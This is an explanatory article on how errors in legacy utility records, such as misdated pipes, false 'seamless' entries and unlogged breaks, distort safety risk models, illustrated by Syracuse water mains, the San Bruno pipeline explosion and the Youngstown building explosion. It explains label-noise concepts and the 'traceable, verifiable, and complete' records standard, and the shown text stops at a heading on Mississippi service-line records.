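# Safety risk models trained on systematically wrong legacy records

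## How records become predictions of risk

Water companies, gas networks, railways and their regulators use risk models to decide which assets to inspect, repair or replace first. A risk model is a statistical formula or machine-learning program that estimates from past records how likely each asset is to fail. The records are often much older than the model, and include hand-drawn maps, repair logs and incident reports that people compiled for other purposes. Many contain mistakes, which can cluster in one district, one construction period or one contractor's paperwork. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they train on human or automatic judgements that are systematically wrong.

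### From a field notebook to a decision to dig

*Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Syracuse, New York, recorded its water mains. An invented main under a residential block can illustrate the process. When it was laid, a field engineer sketched its position in a notebook and noted its material and diameter. Much later, the Water Department digitised the notebooks into a mapping database, where about 500 miles of main became some 36,000 rows. The rows gave locations, but only 2% had an age, a material and a diameter.

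The researchers inferred the missing data. They searched old property tax records for the year the city assessed a home on the block, and used that year as the pipe's installation date. They assumed that pipes dated before 1920 were cast iron and that those dated after 1960 were ductile iron, a later and less brittle material. For the years between, they went back to the notebooks, which an intern digitised by hand. They applied the values from a single block to every block on the street.

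Syracuse replaces mains a whole block at a time, so the researchers merged the pipe rows into one row for each of 5,263 city blocks. Where pipes on a block differed, they kept the earliest installation year, the material that covered most of the length and the smallest diameter. Each training example listed a block's characteristics and was labeled 1 if the city's work orders showed a break in the following three years and 0 if they did not. The researchers used these examples to train a model that gives every block a risk score by adding together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

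The city could afford to replace the mains on about 52 blocks every three years. In a test on historical data, 32 of the 52 highest-scoring blocks (62%) had a break within three years. The share would have been 48% if blocks were ranked by their number of past breaks, and only 10% if they were ranked by pipe age, which is barely better than picking at random. So the city has a reason to replace the invented block's main if the block ranks 40th, but will leave it in place until it leaks if the block ranks 400th.

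### Label, feature and exposure

In this story, the work order serves as a label, the answer that the program is trained to reproduce. Suppose the main on one block breaks and the crew writes down the address of a corner house that belongs to the next block. The broken main is then labeled 0, for no break, and the intact main on the next block is labeled 1, so one wrong address hides a real failure and adds a false one. Labels can also be too coarse. In Syracuse, a hairline crack and the collapse of a whole street both went into the work orders as "Main Break/Leak".

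Material, diameter and soil type are features, the characteristics from which the program predicts. An error in a feature attaches a correct outcome to the wrong kind of pipe. For example, the tax-record rule will misdate any main that the city had already replaced. A ductile-iron pipe laid in 1965 in front of a house from 1910 is recorded as cast iron and as more than fifty years older than it is. If that pipe then runs for a decade without a break, the program treats the decade as evidence that old cast iron is reliable. The error also affects the block's own risk score, which the program calculates as if the replaced pipe were still there.

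Exposure, the denominator of any failure rate, is the amount of pipe at risk multiplied by its time in service. Scheidegger, Scholten and colleagues (2013), in *Extension of pipe failure models to consider the absence of data from replaced pipes*, pointed out that utilities' data sets often omit replaced pipes, and that pipes with frequent failures are most likely to be missing. In an invented example, 20 of 100 mains break 40 times between them over ten years, and the other 80 break 8 times. The true rate is 48 breaks in 1,000 pipe-years. If the utility replaces the 20 mains at the end of the decade and deletes their rows, the remaining data show 8 breaks in 800 pipe-years, about a fifth of the true rate. If a removed pipe instead stays on the map, it appears to have extra years of service without a break. A pipe that was never mapped gets no score.

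One entry can fill several of these roles. The number of past breaks was the most important feature in the Syracuse model, so an unlogged break lowers the label for one period and the break count used as a feature for the next. British gas networks rank their old iron mains with a model in which a pipe's score depends on its own earlier failures and on recent failures of other pipes within 50 metres, according to *Review of progress of the Iron Mains Risk Reduction Programme* (2024) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An unlogged fracture can therefore make the neighbouring pipes look safer too.

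### Error rates and notation

The true label is the actual state of an asset or event, and the recorded label is the entry in the record. Both are 1 for a failure and 0 for none. This section uses x for the features of a case, such as age, material and district, when describing how the two labels differ.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| η(x) | true failure probability | chance that a case with features x really fails |
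| ρ1(x) | miss rate | chance that a real failure is absent from the record |
| 1 − ρ1(x) | capture probability | chance that a real failure enters the record |
| ρ0(x) | false-record rate | chance that the record shows a failure where none exists |
| r(x) | recorded failure probability | chance that the record shows a failure, real or not |

A failure appears in the record either because it happened and someone logged it, or because it did not happen and someone logged it anyway. Adding the two gives

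r(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) η(x) + ρ0(x) (1 − η(x)).

Suppose that 9% of blocks have a break, that crews fail to log one break in five, and that one sound block in a hundred is mistakenly recorded as having a break. Then r(x), the share of blocks with a recorded break, is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.91, or about 8.1%. A program that fits the records perfectly will predict 8.1% instead of the true 9%, because its training data contain only the recorded labels.

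Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, write the same relation as r(x) = [1 − ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)] η(x) + ρ0(x). If the two error rates add up to exactly 1, the bracketed term is zero and the recorded probability no longer depends on the true one. Zhu et al. therefore assume a sum below 1 for every x. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes for constant rates that either one can still be large. For example, a logbook that misses 60% of failures remains informative if it contains few false ones.

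### Random and structured error

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, distinguish three kinds of noise. Noise is "completely at random" when ρ1 and ρ0 are equal and constant, as when a clerk hits the wrong key once in a hundred entries, whatever the job. Noise is "at random" when the error depends on the true class but each rate is the same for every pipe. This happens if crews all over the city skip the paperwork for one break in five but hardly ever log a break that did not happen. Noise is "not at random" when the error rates also differ between pipes. For example, if crews in one old district patch small leaks on cast iron without filing anything, while crews in the suburbs file every job, then ρ1(x) varies with district and material.

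Error is random if its probability does not depend on the features once the true label is given, and structured if it does. The clerk's errors and those from the city-wide habit of skipping paperwork are random in this sense, while those in the old district are structured. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, makes the same distinction between "instance-independent" and "instance-dependent" noise. The distinction matters because structured error can change which pipes appear riskier than others.

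Whether an error is structured depends partly on the model. A model might have no field for the contractor, even though one contractor logs every pipe break and another logs only half. If both firms work on the same mix of pipes, every kind of pipe has the same miss rate. But if the second firm looks after the oldest mains, old pipes have a higher miss rate than new ones, and the error is structured.

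Many papers would call the old district's error "systematic", but the word has no settled meaning. Zhu and his co-authors use it for confusion between classes, such as annotators labelling wolves as huskies at a steady rate whatever the picture, which is random error in the sense above. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which covers data sets mined from scientific papers, a systematic error is one that repeats across sources, such as a unit that every extraction misreads in the same way. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) uses the word for errors with a common cause, which a single fix can remove. A software fault that deleted every fifth break report across a city would be systematic by that last definition but random with respect to the features of the pipes. Usage of "at random" also varies. Diochnos applies it to feature-dependent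 error, reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses, and adds that no three-way division is universally accepted.

### Ranking and calibration

Ranking is the order in which a model places cases by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and real frequencies. Among blocks with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should break. The selection of 52 blocks out of 5,263 is a test of ranking. To test calibration, Kumar and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared each band's average with the share of blocks that broke. The low bands agreed well, the middle ones were slightly too high and the top one was too low, though the top band held only six blocks. Both tests counted recorded breaks, so they can show that a model agrees with r(x), but not how far r(x) is from η(x).

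A model can rank usefully even when its probabilities are far off. The British gas score is meant to estimate explosion incidents per kilometre per year. It multiplies estimates of how often a pipe will fail, how often escaping gas will enter a building and how often that will cause an explosion. Until a recalibration in June 2020, the model predicted roughly ten times too many incidents. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change their order, and in 2017/18 the highest-scoring fifth of the small-diameter network by length still accounted for 43% of the events in which gas entered a building, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

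The effect of the poor calibration depended on how the score was used. Gas networks must remove every iron main of 8 inches or less within 30 metres of a building by 2032, so they use the score mainly to help decide which of these pipes to remove first. For pipes between 8 and 18 inches, they compare the score with a fixed threshold, and under the policy for 2021 to 2026 a pipe below it required no action. Recalibration lowered the scores, but most thresholds stayed the same. In one southern English zone, the length of pipe in this size range above the threshold fell from 14 km in 2017/18 to zero in 2022/23. The network there had to remove a small pipe scoring 40.1 but could leave a larger one scoring 231 in place. HSE criticised the networks for treating a relative score as an absolute risk. In its *Enforcement policy for the iron mains risk reduction programme 2026 to 2031*, HSE keeps the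 threshold but tells operators to set it by a method that addresses this criticism.

### Why safety records are a hard case

Because failures are rare, even a low rate of false records can make most recorded failures false. In the Australian Water Association's *Survival analysis of water pipelines*, the yearly chance that a main fails is 0.03% at age 65 and 0.55% at age 134. With a false-record rate of 1% a year and a miss rate of 20%, the formula above implies that about 69% of recorded failures would be false among the 134-year-old pipes, and about 98% among the 65-year-old pipes. The same false-record rate did little harm in the Syracuse example, where 9% of blocks had breaks. Serious accidents are even rarer. Britain's gas distribution pipes caused 86 incidents, with 21 deaths, from 1990 to 2010. Rarity also makes overall accuracy a poor measure of a model, since one that predicted "no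 break" for every block in Syracuse would be right about 91% of the time.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity. An unnecessary excavation wastes a crew's time and digs up a stretch of road, whereas a missed gas leak can destroy a house. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a replacement, and the replacement would prevent it, replacement has the lower expected cost whenever η(x) exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. If the records halve the apparent risk, a pipe with a 3% risk appears to have a 1.5% risk and is not replaced, while a pipe with a 60% risk still qualifies for replacement at 30%. Most research on label errors has aimed at overall accuracy and neglected settings where one kind of mistake needs tighter control than the other, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

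Errors in the records are also hard to detect. Nobody can tell what a buried pipe is made of from the street, and a blank failure history may mean that nothing broke or that nobody recorded it. HSE's reviewers found signs of possible error when they compared network records from three different years, covering some 863,000 lengths of pipe. The recorded material, diameter class or pressure of 1,745 pipes changed from one year to another. Such changes affected 0.2% of all the pipes, but 0.5% of those that had failed and 1.5% of those from which gas had entered a building.

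The reviewers' explanation is that crews resurvey a pipe after it fails and correct the entry, while errors on intact pipes remain. If so, the true share of pipes with a wrong entry is about 1% or more. Another possible explanation is that wrongly recorded pipes fail more often, perhaps because their owners maintain them according to the wrong record. The comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, many of the corrections came after failures that correct records might have helped to predict. In San Bruno, California, such an error was discovered only after a gas pipeline exploded in 2010.

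## Wrong asset maps and the San Bruno pipeline explosion

An asset map combines a drawing of where each pipe runs with a table of attributes such as material, diameter, wall thickness and year of installation. Errors in the drawing endanger people who dig nearby, while errors in the table give a risk model false inputs and can last for decades if the pipe never fails.

### How maps and tables go wrong

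Some maps are wrong from the start. A crew may shift a trench two metres from the designed route to avoid a sewer. If nobody records the change in an as-built drawing, and the office files the design instead, the map shows a route the pipe never took. Other maps become wrong later. Surveyors often recorded a main's position as its distance from a kerb or the corner of a building. Once the city has widened the road, a crew looking for a main "eight feet from the kerb" will measure from the new kerb and dig in the wrong place. These errors come in clusters, because widening a road makes the records wrong for every main measured from its kerb, and a contractor who never made as-built drawings can leave the map of a whole housing estate wrong.

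The records of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas to much of northern California, contain examples of other faults. *Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts* (Felts, 2012) describes many of them. Felts, an engineer and lawyer, testified against the company for the enforcement staff of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator. Her evidence comes from one side of a dispute, but much of it consists of PG&E's own documents and written answers.

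Utilities often leave disused mains in the ground, and if one is missing from the map, a crew that uncovers it can mistake it for the live main. In 1979 PG&E instructed its drafters to remove "salvaged and abandoned mains" from its maps. Removing the salvaged mains also erased part of the network's history, because PG&E had dug up those pipes to use again elsewhere.

Many attributes are guesses. A program may not run with an empty field, so someone fills it with a typical value, which looks just like a measured one unless a flag marks it as assumed. The regulator's staff asked PG&E how many miles of its transmission pipeline had at least one assumed or unknown value. The company answered about 5,324 miles, which was the whole system. A segment counted even if only one value was a guess, and the guess may have been right, so the figure does not show that every mile had a wrong entry.

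In May 2010 a PG&E engineer noted that the records lacked several items required by the company's procedure for one type of cracking, including the pipe's manufacturer, test history and year of installation. The engineer planned to reclassify these items from "required" to "desired" and to collect the facts whenever a crew dug up one of the pipes.

Computerising records copies old errors and can make them harder to trace. PG&E transferred data from paper job files to summary sheets, and in the 1990s from the sheets to a geographic information system (GIS), a database linked to a map. It could find no documentation of a quality check on either transfer. One GIS entry showed a gas pressure test in 1961 on Segment 180, the stretch of pipe that later exploded in San Bruno. PG&E had no record of the test itself, and believed the entry came from a report it had sent to the regulator in 1968. That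 report dated the segment to 1948, although PG&E had rebuilt it on a new route in 1956. Felts concluded that the company had already misplaced the records of the rebuilding by 1968.

PG&E lost or discarded older documents, which made it harder to compare the GIS with them. From 1969 its policy required a history file for each high-pressure pipeline, recording leaks, repairs, tests and inspections. Head office cancelled the policy in 1987, in a memo that also dropped rules on service emblems and retirement lunches. In 2011 PG&E could not produce any of the files. It also acknowledged that staff might have misplaced or thrown out other records during office moves in the 1980s and 1990s.

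A correction can be doubtful if nobody can check it against the facts. PG&E recorded two different maximum pressures for the part of the line that runs through San Bruno, and either might be wrong. From 1978 to 2003, its records gave 390 pounds per square inch (psi). In December 2003 someone crossed out that figure on a log and wrote 400, citing readings from October 1968. PG&E said local staff had picked out the wrong peak reading in the 1970s. Felts objected that no surviving record explained the lower figure or showed that anyone had validated it before raising it.

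### Pooling maps in the National Underground Asset Register

Where many companies have pipes and cables under the same street, each company's records cover only some of them. Britain's government has brought many of these records together. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *National Underground Asset Register (NUAR)*, the register has been operational since December 2025 and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It holds data from more than 350 asset owners on over 3 million kilometres of pipes and cables. All the major gas, electricity and water providers are in it, along with a significant proportion of telecommunications networks. The department expects the number of owners to exceed 600.

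The register mainly makes maps easier to access. A worker planning to dig would otherwise have to contact several organisations and wait more than six days on average for their maps. The register shows these maps together immediately, so the worker is less likely to overlook an owner or rely on an old printout. Combining the maps can also reveal some contradictions, such as a gas main and a water main that appear to occupy the same space.

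But pooling records does not check them against what is in the ground. If a water company has drawn a main two metres from its true position, the shared map repeats the error. Cables that nobody mapped are still missing, and assumed pipe materials are still unverified. People may even trust a neat digital line more than the sketch it came from, unless the map also shows a grade for the quality of the underlying survey. The department addresses accuracy only by mentioning features that improve the data's quality over time. It leaves excavators responsible for deciding how to use the register when they plan a safe dig.

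### The pipe under San Bruno

PG&E had combined its own transmission records in one database more than a decade before the explosion. At 6:11 pm on 9 September 2010, its Line 132, a gas pipeline 30 inches in diameter, burst under a residential area of San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the accident and published its findings in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The rupture left a crater 72 feet long and 26 feet wide, and a 28-foot piece of pipe landed 100 feet away. The gas ignited, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70 more. Eight people died. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

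Soon after, the company told investigators that the pipe was seamless, which is what its GIS showed. Seamless pipe has no weld along its length, while the other common type is made by rolling a flat steel plate into a tube and welding the join. The wreckage in the street had plainly split along such a weld. Felts pointed out that the database entry was also impossible, because nobody has ever manufactured seamless pipe 30 inches in diameter. PG&E conceded that such pipe was not available when it built the segment.

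Like the GIS, the as-built drawings wrongly marked the pipe as seamless, according to a safety board finding that CPUC quoted in its 2011 order opening an investigation of the company's records. Other records conflicted with the drawings. According to PG&E's *Integrity Management* (2012), a chapter of the company's defence, the original 1956 job file called for double submerged arc welded pipe, which has a lengthwise seam welded from both inside and outside. Engineers regarded it as among the best welded pipe.

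The database listed the pipe as seamless and the job file listed it as double-welded, but neither description fitted the piece that failed. The rupture began in one of six short lengths of pipe, known as pups, that a crew had joined together. That pup's lengthwise seam was only partly welded, and five of the six pups would not have met the accepted standards of 1956. Correcting the database from the job file would therefore have replaced one wrong entry with another, at least for those few feet of pipe.

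### Why the installation date did not give the age

After the accident, PG&E tried to trace the 1,851 feet of pipe needed for the 1956 project. About 1,186 feet was a mixture of reconditioned pipe from 1948, 1949 and 1953. Another 479 feet was supposedly seamless and noted as salvaged. For 73 feet, the stores records listed neither a wall thickness nor a strength. The company never identified the source of the piece that failed.

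Reusing pipe was normal and can be safe. PG&E told the regulator in 1957 that old pipe was generally sound and that reuse should be allowed after proper inspection, repair and testing. Felts says that PG&E never set up a general programme to do this, although she mentions a special inspection process for one manufacturer's pipe. The company also had no policy of tracking where reused pipe went. Some early drawings and accounts recorded it, but by the 1980s PG&E could no longer trace reused pipe through the system.

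The history of Line 132 shows why tracking mattered. When PG&E laid part of the line in 1948, inspectors X-rayed about 10% of the welds. They found cracks, gas pockets and other flaws, had some welds repaired and accepted others as they were. PG&E later dug up sections of this pipe to make way for development and sent them to its yard for reuse. The inspection reports stayed in the 1948 job file, so a crew that received the pipe for another project would not have known about them.

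A risk model that calculates a pipe's age from its installation date always underestimates the age of reused pipe. Pipe from 1948 that PG&E relaid in 1956 appears eight years too young. The gap could be much larger, since the company took up some pipe from the 1920s and 1930s and reused it in the 1950s and 1960s. The error affects only the segments that PG&E built from salvaged pipe, and a general adjustment could not correct it because nobody knew which segments those were.

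### How PG&E scored its pipes

PG&E hired the engineering company Bechtel in 1983 to help it decide which pipes to replace first. Bechtel delivered a points system in 1984. The company later expanded it but kept the basic idea of multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its consequences. The table gives the weights that Felts lists for the two versions. Her list for 1984 adds up to only 80%, and the two sets of categories do not match, so a line-by-line comparison is rough.

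| 1984 factor | Weight | Factor in the later model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe age | 40% | Third-party damage, such as a digger hitting the pipe | 45% |
| Leak history | 15% | External corrosion | 25% |
| Weld type | 10% | Ground movement | 20% |
| Type of pressure test | 10% | Design and materials | 10% |
| Coating type | 4% | | |
| Pipe quality and future performance | 1% | | |

The 1984 model gave the most weight to age, which it calculated from the installation date, and the next most to leak history. PG&E's engineers told Bechtel they had little confidence in the leak history because they thought many leaks had gone unrecorded. Bechtel also built in the assumption that a segment rarely has more than two leaks, but Felts found many segments with more in the company's job files. Her examples from early replacement projects include one section with 38 leak repairs and another with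 23 leaks. If a scale stops at two, a pipe with 23 leaks scores no higher than a pipe with two, so the model can't distinguish the worst segments even when their leaks have been recorded. According to Felts, the later model still contained the two-leak assumption.

Confidence in other inputs was also low, with Bechtel reporting 58% for the recorded coating type and 46% for the coating's condition. In 1985 PG&E sent each division a printout with the missing data marked in yellow, and asked staff to fill the gaps from their own knowledge or by asking retired employees. Employees may remember facts that no file contains, but remembered values need labels to distinguish them from documented ones.

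Bechtel gave pipe quality, including pipe type and lengthwise seams, a weight of 1% because PG&E operated its lines at pressures that met the state's safety standard. That reasoning was sound only if PG&E knew what each pipe was made of. Bechtel's "weld type" factor left out lengthwise seams because it covered only the welds that join one length of pipe to the next.

A 1994 revision left out every segment with incomplete or unknown data and every segment installed after 1940, on the theory that later welding methods carried a low risk. Segment 180, built in 1956, was therefore excluded by its date alone. Excluding unknown data is the more general problem. It makes the remaining table look complete, but a missing record does not show what condition the pipe is in, and poor records may even accompany poor construction. If a utility cannot score a pipe and has no other reason to inspect it,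 the pipe is left out of the inspection plan.

In the 1980s, PG&E planned to replace all of Line 132, with work to start in 1999. It never completed the replacement, so it scored and ranked the line's remaining old segments along with everything else.

By 2004, federal rules required pipeline operators to assess the risks to transmission pipes in populated areas, and PG&E adapted its model. Within the 10% for design and materials, the design of the lengthwise seam counted for 3 points out of 100 and pipe age for 1. Seam design could therefore change a pipe's score for likelihood of failure by at most 3 points, while exposure to careless digging could change it by 45. Felts suggests that PG&E may have shifted the weights because it lacked historical records, but she offers no document that shows this motive. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PG&E, the NTSB found that the company's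 programme significantly understated the threats from external corrosion and from design and manufacturing, and overstated those from third-party damage and ground movement.

### What carries over to trained models

In 2009, PG&E's risk model was a spreadsheet with 19,963 rows, one per pipeline segment, and 342 columns. People set the weights using expert judgement and industry experience, and the spreadsheet added up the points. San Bruno is therefore not an example of a machine-learning model trained on bad data.

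Some of its weaknesses also apply to a trained model like the one in Syracuse. Under either method, a false attribute distorts the pipe's own score. In a points system, the error doesn't affect other pipes' scores, because the weights are already fixed. In a trained model, it can also distort the scores of pipes with correct records, just as a misdated main in Syracuse could make old cast iron look reliable. Reused pipe could have the opposite effect. If pipe from the 1920s often failed in segments recorded as 1955, the model would assign a higher risk to all pipe with that date, including pipe that was new when PG&E laid it.

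Training might also have corrected some of the experts' mistakes. The board wanted PG&E's model to reflect the company's own leaks, failures and incidents, as a trained model is meant to do. But the company's failure records were weak. In 2006 its staff found reports of 13 leaks on Line 132 between 1964 and 1988, and could determine the cause of only one. A model cannot learn how much corrosion matters from leaks without a recorded cause. It would also have learned little about the defect that caused the explosion, because PG&E knew of no earlier long-seam failures in double submerged arc welded pipe anywhere in the industry.

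### Whether a correct record would have changed the outcome

PG&E admitted that the seamless entry was wrong but denied that it had contributed to the accident. Its engineers gave seamless and double-welded pipe the same joint factor, 1.0, which means they treated the seam as if it were as strong as the rest of the pipe. Neither type counted as having a manufacturing threat. The company argued that if someone had noticed the impossible entry and checked the job file, they would have changed "seamless" to "double submerged arc welded" and proceeded exactly as before.

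PG&E also argued that the risk score had not delayed an inspection. The score determined when PG&E assessed a segment, while a separate list of threats determined how. Segment 180 was in the higher-risk half of the pipes covered by the federal rules, and the company assessed it by the end of 2007. But the threat list gave external corrosion as the main danger, so PG&E chose a method for finding corrosion, which could not detect a bad seam. This defence is persuasive about the ranking, and it weakens Felts's claim that the model was probably "entirely useless". The segment that exploded had not ranked especially low, and Felts did not test the model's scores against later failures.

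The argument about the seam entry holds only if "correct" means consistent with the job file. If PG&E had known what was actually in the ground, the result would have been different. The company said it would have replaced the section if it had known that three of the pups had no interior welds. The important gap was the lack of any record of those pieces. Felts argues that orderly records of purchase, salvage and inspection would have kept the failed piece out of the project. Inspecting the pipe would also have kept it out, because the weld defect was visible when the crew installed it.

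An empty field might have been safer than the false entry "seamless". When PG&E did not know a pipe's seam type, it assumed a joint factor of 0.8, which signalled a possible manufacturing threat and triggered further investigation. The false entry prevented that investigation, though it might have ended with the job file and its reassuring description anyway.

PG&E also defended its use of assumed values. For a pipe of unknown strength, it used the weakest specification it had bought in the period when the pipe was installed, rather than the much lower federal default of 24,000 psi. It said that giving every poorly documented pipe the most pessimistic value would push pipes with a greater real risk down the list. This is a fair objection, because raising one pipe in a ranking lowers another. But the company's method depends on correct purchasing records and installation dates. It fails for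 salvaged pipe, because a pipe made in 1930 and reused in 1956 would be assigned a 1956 specification.

The company also pointed out that regulators had audited its programme in 2005 and 2010 without raising these problems. The safety board agreed about the audits and blamed the auditors as well. Another NTSB letter titled *Safety Recommendation* (2011), addressed to the federal pipeline regulator, noted that the official inspection protocol did not formally call for a check of the operator's database. State auditors had made random spot checks and confirmed that PG&E used suitably cautious values where data were unknown. Such a check would not catch the error for Segment 180, because its field had been filled in. The federal rules also set no deadline for replacing missing or assumed values, so the false entry remained until the explosion.

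### Cause and penalties

The NTSB gave two probable causes. The first was PG&E's poor quality control in 1956, which allowed the installation of a badly welded pipe with a visible flaw. The flaw grew until the pipe broke under a pressure increase that followed poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas. The second was PG&E's inadequate programme for managing the pipeline's integrity, which failed to find and remove the defective section. The board also blamed the state and federal exemption of older pipelines from pressure testing, and the state regulator's failure to notice the weaknesses in PG&E's programme.

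The false database entry is part of the board's case against the integrity programme, but this statement does not list it as a cause. The programme's first listed fault was that the GIS lacked complete and accurate information, which PG&E did not require it to have. The board also faulted the company for ignoring known seam cracks from 1948 and at least one later seam leak on the line. PG&E replied that the later leak, in 1988, was a pinhole about nine miles away, and that such leaks do not lead to ruptures.

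The state's case on records took four years. *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision* (Yip-Kikugawa, 2015), a draft by the administrative law judge in charge, found that PG&E had not kept its transmission records in a way that allowed safe operation. It counted 33 violations, many lasting years, for a total of 350,189 days, and found that the company had given the regulator's staff incorrect and misleading answers. PG&E dates the final decision on penalties to 9 April 2015. Good Jobs First, an organisation that tracks corporate penalties, lists $850 million for pipeline safety work, a $300 million fine, $400 million in credits to customers and about $50 million for other safety measures. The total, about $1.6 billion, covered three investigations, so it is not the penalty for bad records alone.

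### "Traceable, verifiable, and complete"

On 3 January 2011, before issuing its final report, the safety board urged PG&E to search for every drawing, specification, test and inspection report on certain pipelines in populated areas. The maximum operating pressure of these lines was not based on an earlier pressure test with water. PG&E was to use "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records to calculate a valid pressure limit from the weakest part of each line, or test the pipe if it could not. The recommendations covered more than 1,800 miles of pipeline.

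The reason for the demand is that a calculated pressure limit can be no better than the attributes behind it. Steel pipe begins to yield at a pressure of roughly

P = 2 × strength × wall thickness ÷ diameter.

PG&E's records for Segment 180 gave a strength of 42,000 psi, a wall thickness of 0.375 inches and a diameter of 30 inches. Pipe with those attributes would reach its recorded strength at an internal pressure of 1,050 psi. US design rules for built-up areas allow half of that, or 525 psi, if the seam is as strong as the rest of the pipe. Using the federal default strength of 24,000 psi for unknown pipe lowers the limit to 300 psi, and a joint factor of 0.8, which assumes a weaker seam, lowers it further to 240 psi. PG&E's limit for the line was 400 psi, well below the limit calculated from its records but above both limits for pipe of unknown strength.

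PG&E had not needed either calculation, because a 1970 exemption let operators of older pipelines use the highest pressure they had recorded in the previous five years. The NTSB concluded that without this exemption and an earlier state one, Line 132 would have undergone a pressure test that would probably have exposed the defective pipe.

A record is traceable if someone can follow it back to an original document about that particular pipe, verifiable if separate evidence confirms it, and complete if no necessary part is missing. Each condition addresses a fault in PG&E's files. The 1961 pressure test was not traceable, because the company had only a later report of it. The seamless entry was not verifiable, because the job file contradicted it. The record for the 73 feet of pipe was incomplete, because it gave no thickness or strength.

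Yet documents can meet all three conditions and still share the same error. A purchase order and a construction drawing that both specify double-welded pipe confirm each other, even if the crew added a few pups from the yard without recording them. The requirement to test where records fall short matters because a pressure test acts on the pipe itself, including any undocumented parts. Such a test is a form of field verification, but it shows only that the pipe can withstand a certain pressure, not what it is made of.

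Compliance was slow. By September 2011 PG&E had scanned more than 2.2 million job-file documents into a new system, but as images without searchable text. That month it added a column for salvaged pipe to its list of pipeline features. According to Felts, staff would have to open and read the scanned pages one at a time to fill in the column.

The board also asked federal inspectors to check that every operator, not only PG&E, had a procedure for ensuring complete and accurate data, and to compare each operator's risk model with its actual leaks and failures. Four years later, the NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) reviewed the national programme. The federal requirements had kept failures from corrosion and defective materials low, but the board found no evidence that incidents in populated areas had declined overall. It called for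 better data collection and for an evaluation of whether the approved methods of risk assessment worked.

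## Errors in maintenance logs and incident databases

Maintenance logs, inspection reports and incident databases record what happened to the underground assets shown on an asset map, and they supply most of the labels a risk model learns from. One person notices a fault, another repairs it, and a third, often working elsewhere, picks a code for it. A mistake by any of them can change the recorded label.

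### A gas line disconnected only on paper

Maintenance logs sometimes record jobs as finished that nobody did. On 28 May 2024 an explosion at the Realty Building, a 13-storey block in Youngstown, Ohio, killed a bank employee and put nine other people in hospital. A crew clearing scrap from the basement had sawed into an old, rusty gas pipe that had no meter. Their supervisor had told them it was "dead", but it held gas at about 38 psi.

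The NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas–Fueled Building Explosion* (2025) describes an error in the gas company's records of a service line, the small pipe that connects a building to the gas main. The records contained a September 2015 order to cut the line off from the main, and they listed the valve at the kerb as closed and the line as disconnected. After the explosion, investigators found the valve open and the line still attached to the main.

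The origin of the false entry remains unclear. Normally a crew did the work and then documented it in the company's electronic customer system, but a customer relations employee had typed this entry in by hand. Company representatives said that such entries generally had accompanying paper documents, but they could not find any. A crew may have cut the wrong line, or the employee may have closed an order that no crew had received. The written procedure required crews to disconnect the line but did not require them to look at the cut before processing the order.

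Other safeguards depended on the same records. The gas maps did not show the line, so the worker who marked pipes before a city road project marked the main and the building's active line but not this one. The contractor did not ask the gas company whether the pipe was live. The NTSB thought that even if it had, the company's standard checks might have produced the wrong answer. Enbridge had bought the network only in March 2024 and inherited the false entry with it. In a risk model, a line listed as abandoned has no further exposure and gets no score.

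Enbridge later dug up ten pipelines that its records listed as abandoned around 2015 and found two still under pressure. It also investigated 5,951 other pipelines listed as abandoned, all with inconsistent or unconfirmed data, and found that 79 of them, or 1.3%, were active. If the ten excavated lines had come from a group with the same 1.3% rate, the chance of finding two or more live ones would have been below 1%. This suggests that the false entries cluster around 2015, which would make the error structured. But ten is a small sample, and digging may reveal live pipes that other checks miss. Since August 2024, crews have had to expose the pipe and see that it is cut and capped before completing an order.

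### Wrong assets, symptoms and planned replacements

A crew can also do a job properly but log it against the wrong asset. The NTSB's *UGI Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Explosion and Fire* (2025), which covers an explosion that killed seven people at a sweet factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, includes pictures of a water valve with a gas cover at a street junction. A technician who trusted the cover could log a gas valve inspection without having touched a gas valve. The pictures do not prove that anyone did, but the board found that UGI, the gas company, had not inspected and maintained its valves effectively, and that this delayed shutting off the gas.

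When a crew logs a repair against the wrong asset, the failure totals stay correct if the two assets have the same type and age. But suppose a railway's new signals have barcodes and its old ones do not, and technicians who repair an old signal in the rain scan the nearest barcode. The log then records failures of old signals as failures of new ones, and a model trained on it will underestimate the effect of age.

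Technicians often record a symptom because it is all they can see. In another invented case, a worn bearing overloads a pump's motor and blows the fuse. The technician replaces the fuse and logs a fuse failure. This happens four times before someone replaces the bearing, so the log shows four fuse failures and one bearing failure. The output of a model trained on these codes would favour spending on better fuses. The error is largest for the faults that are hardest to diagnose, because every unsuccessful repair adds another entry for the symptom.

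A maintenance log with only one code for a new part does not distinguish planned replacements from failures. Suppose a railway replaces 100 working relays on schedule at 15 years, and another 3 relays of that age fail. If all 103 jobs have the code "replaced", a model will treat them as 103 failures and predict that relays become extremely unreliable at 15 years. The prediction would then seem to justify the schedule. The correct entry for a working relay is that it lasted at least 15 years, which statisticians call a censored observation. The opposite error occurs when a technician on a planned job finds that the relay has already failed but records the job as routine work, so the log omits a real failure.

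### Missing service-line records in Mississippi

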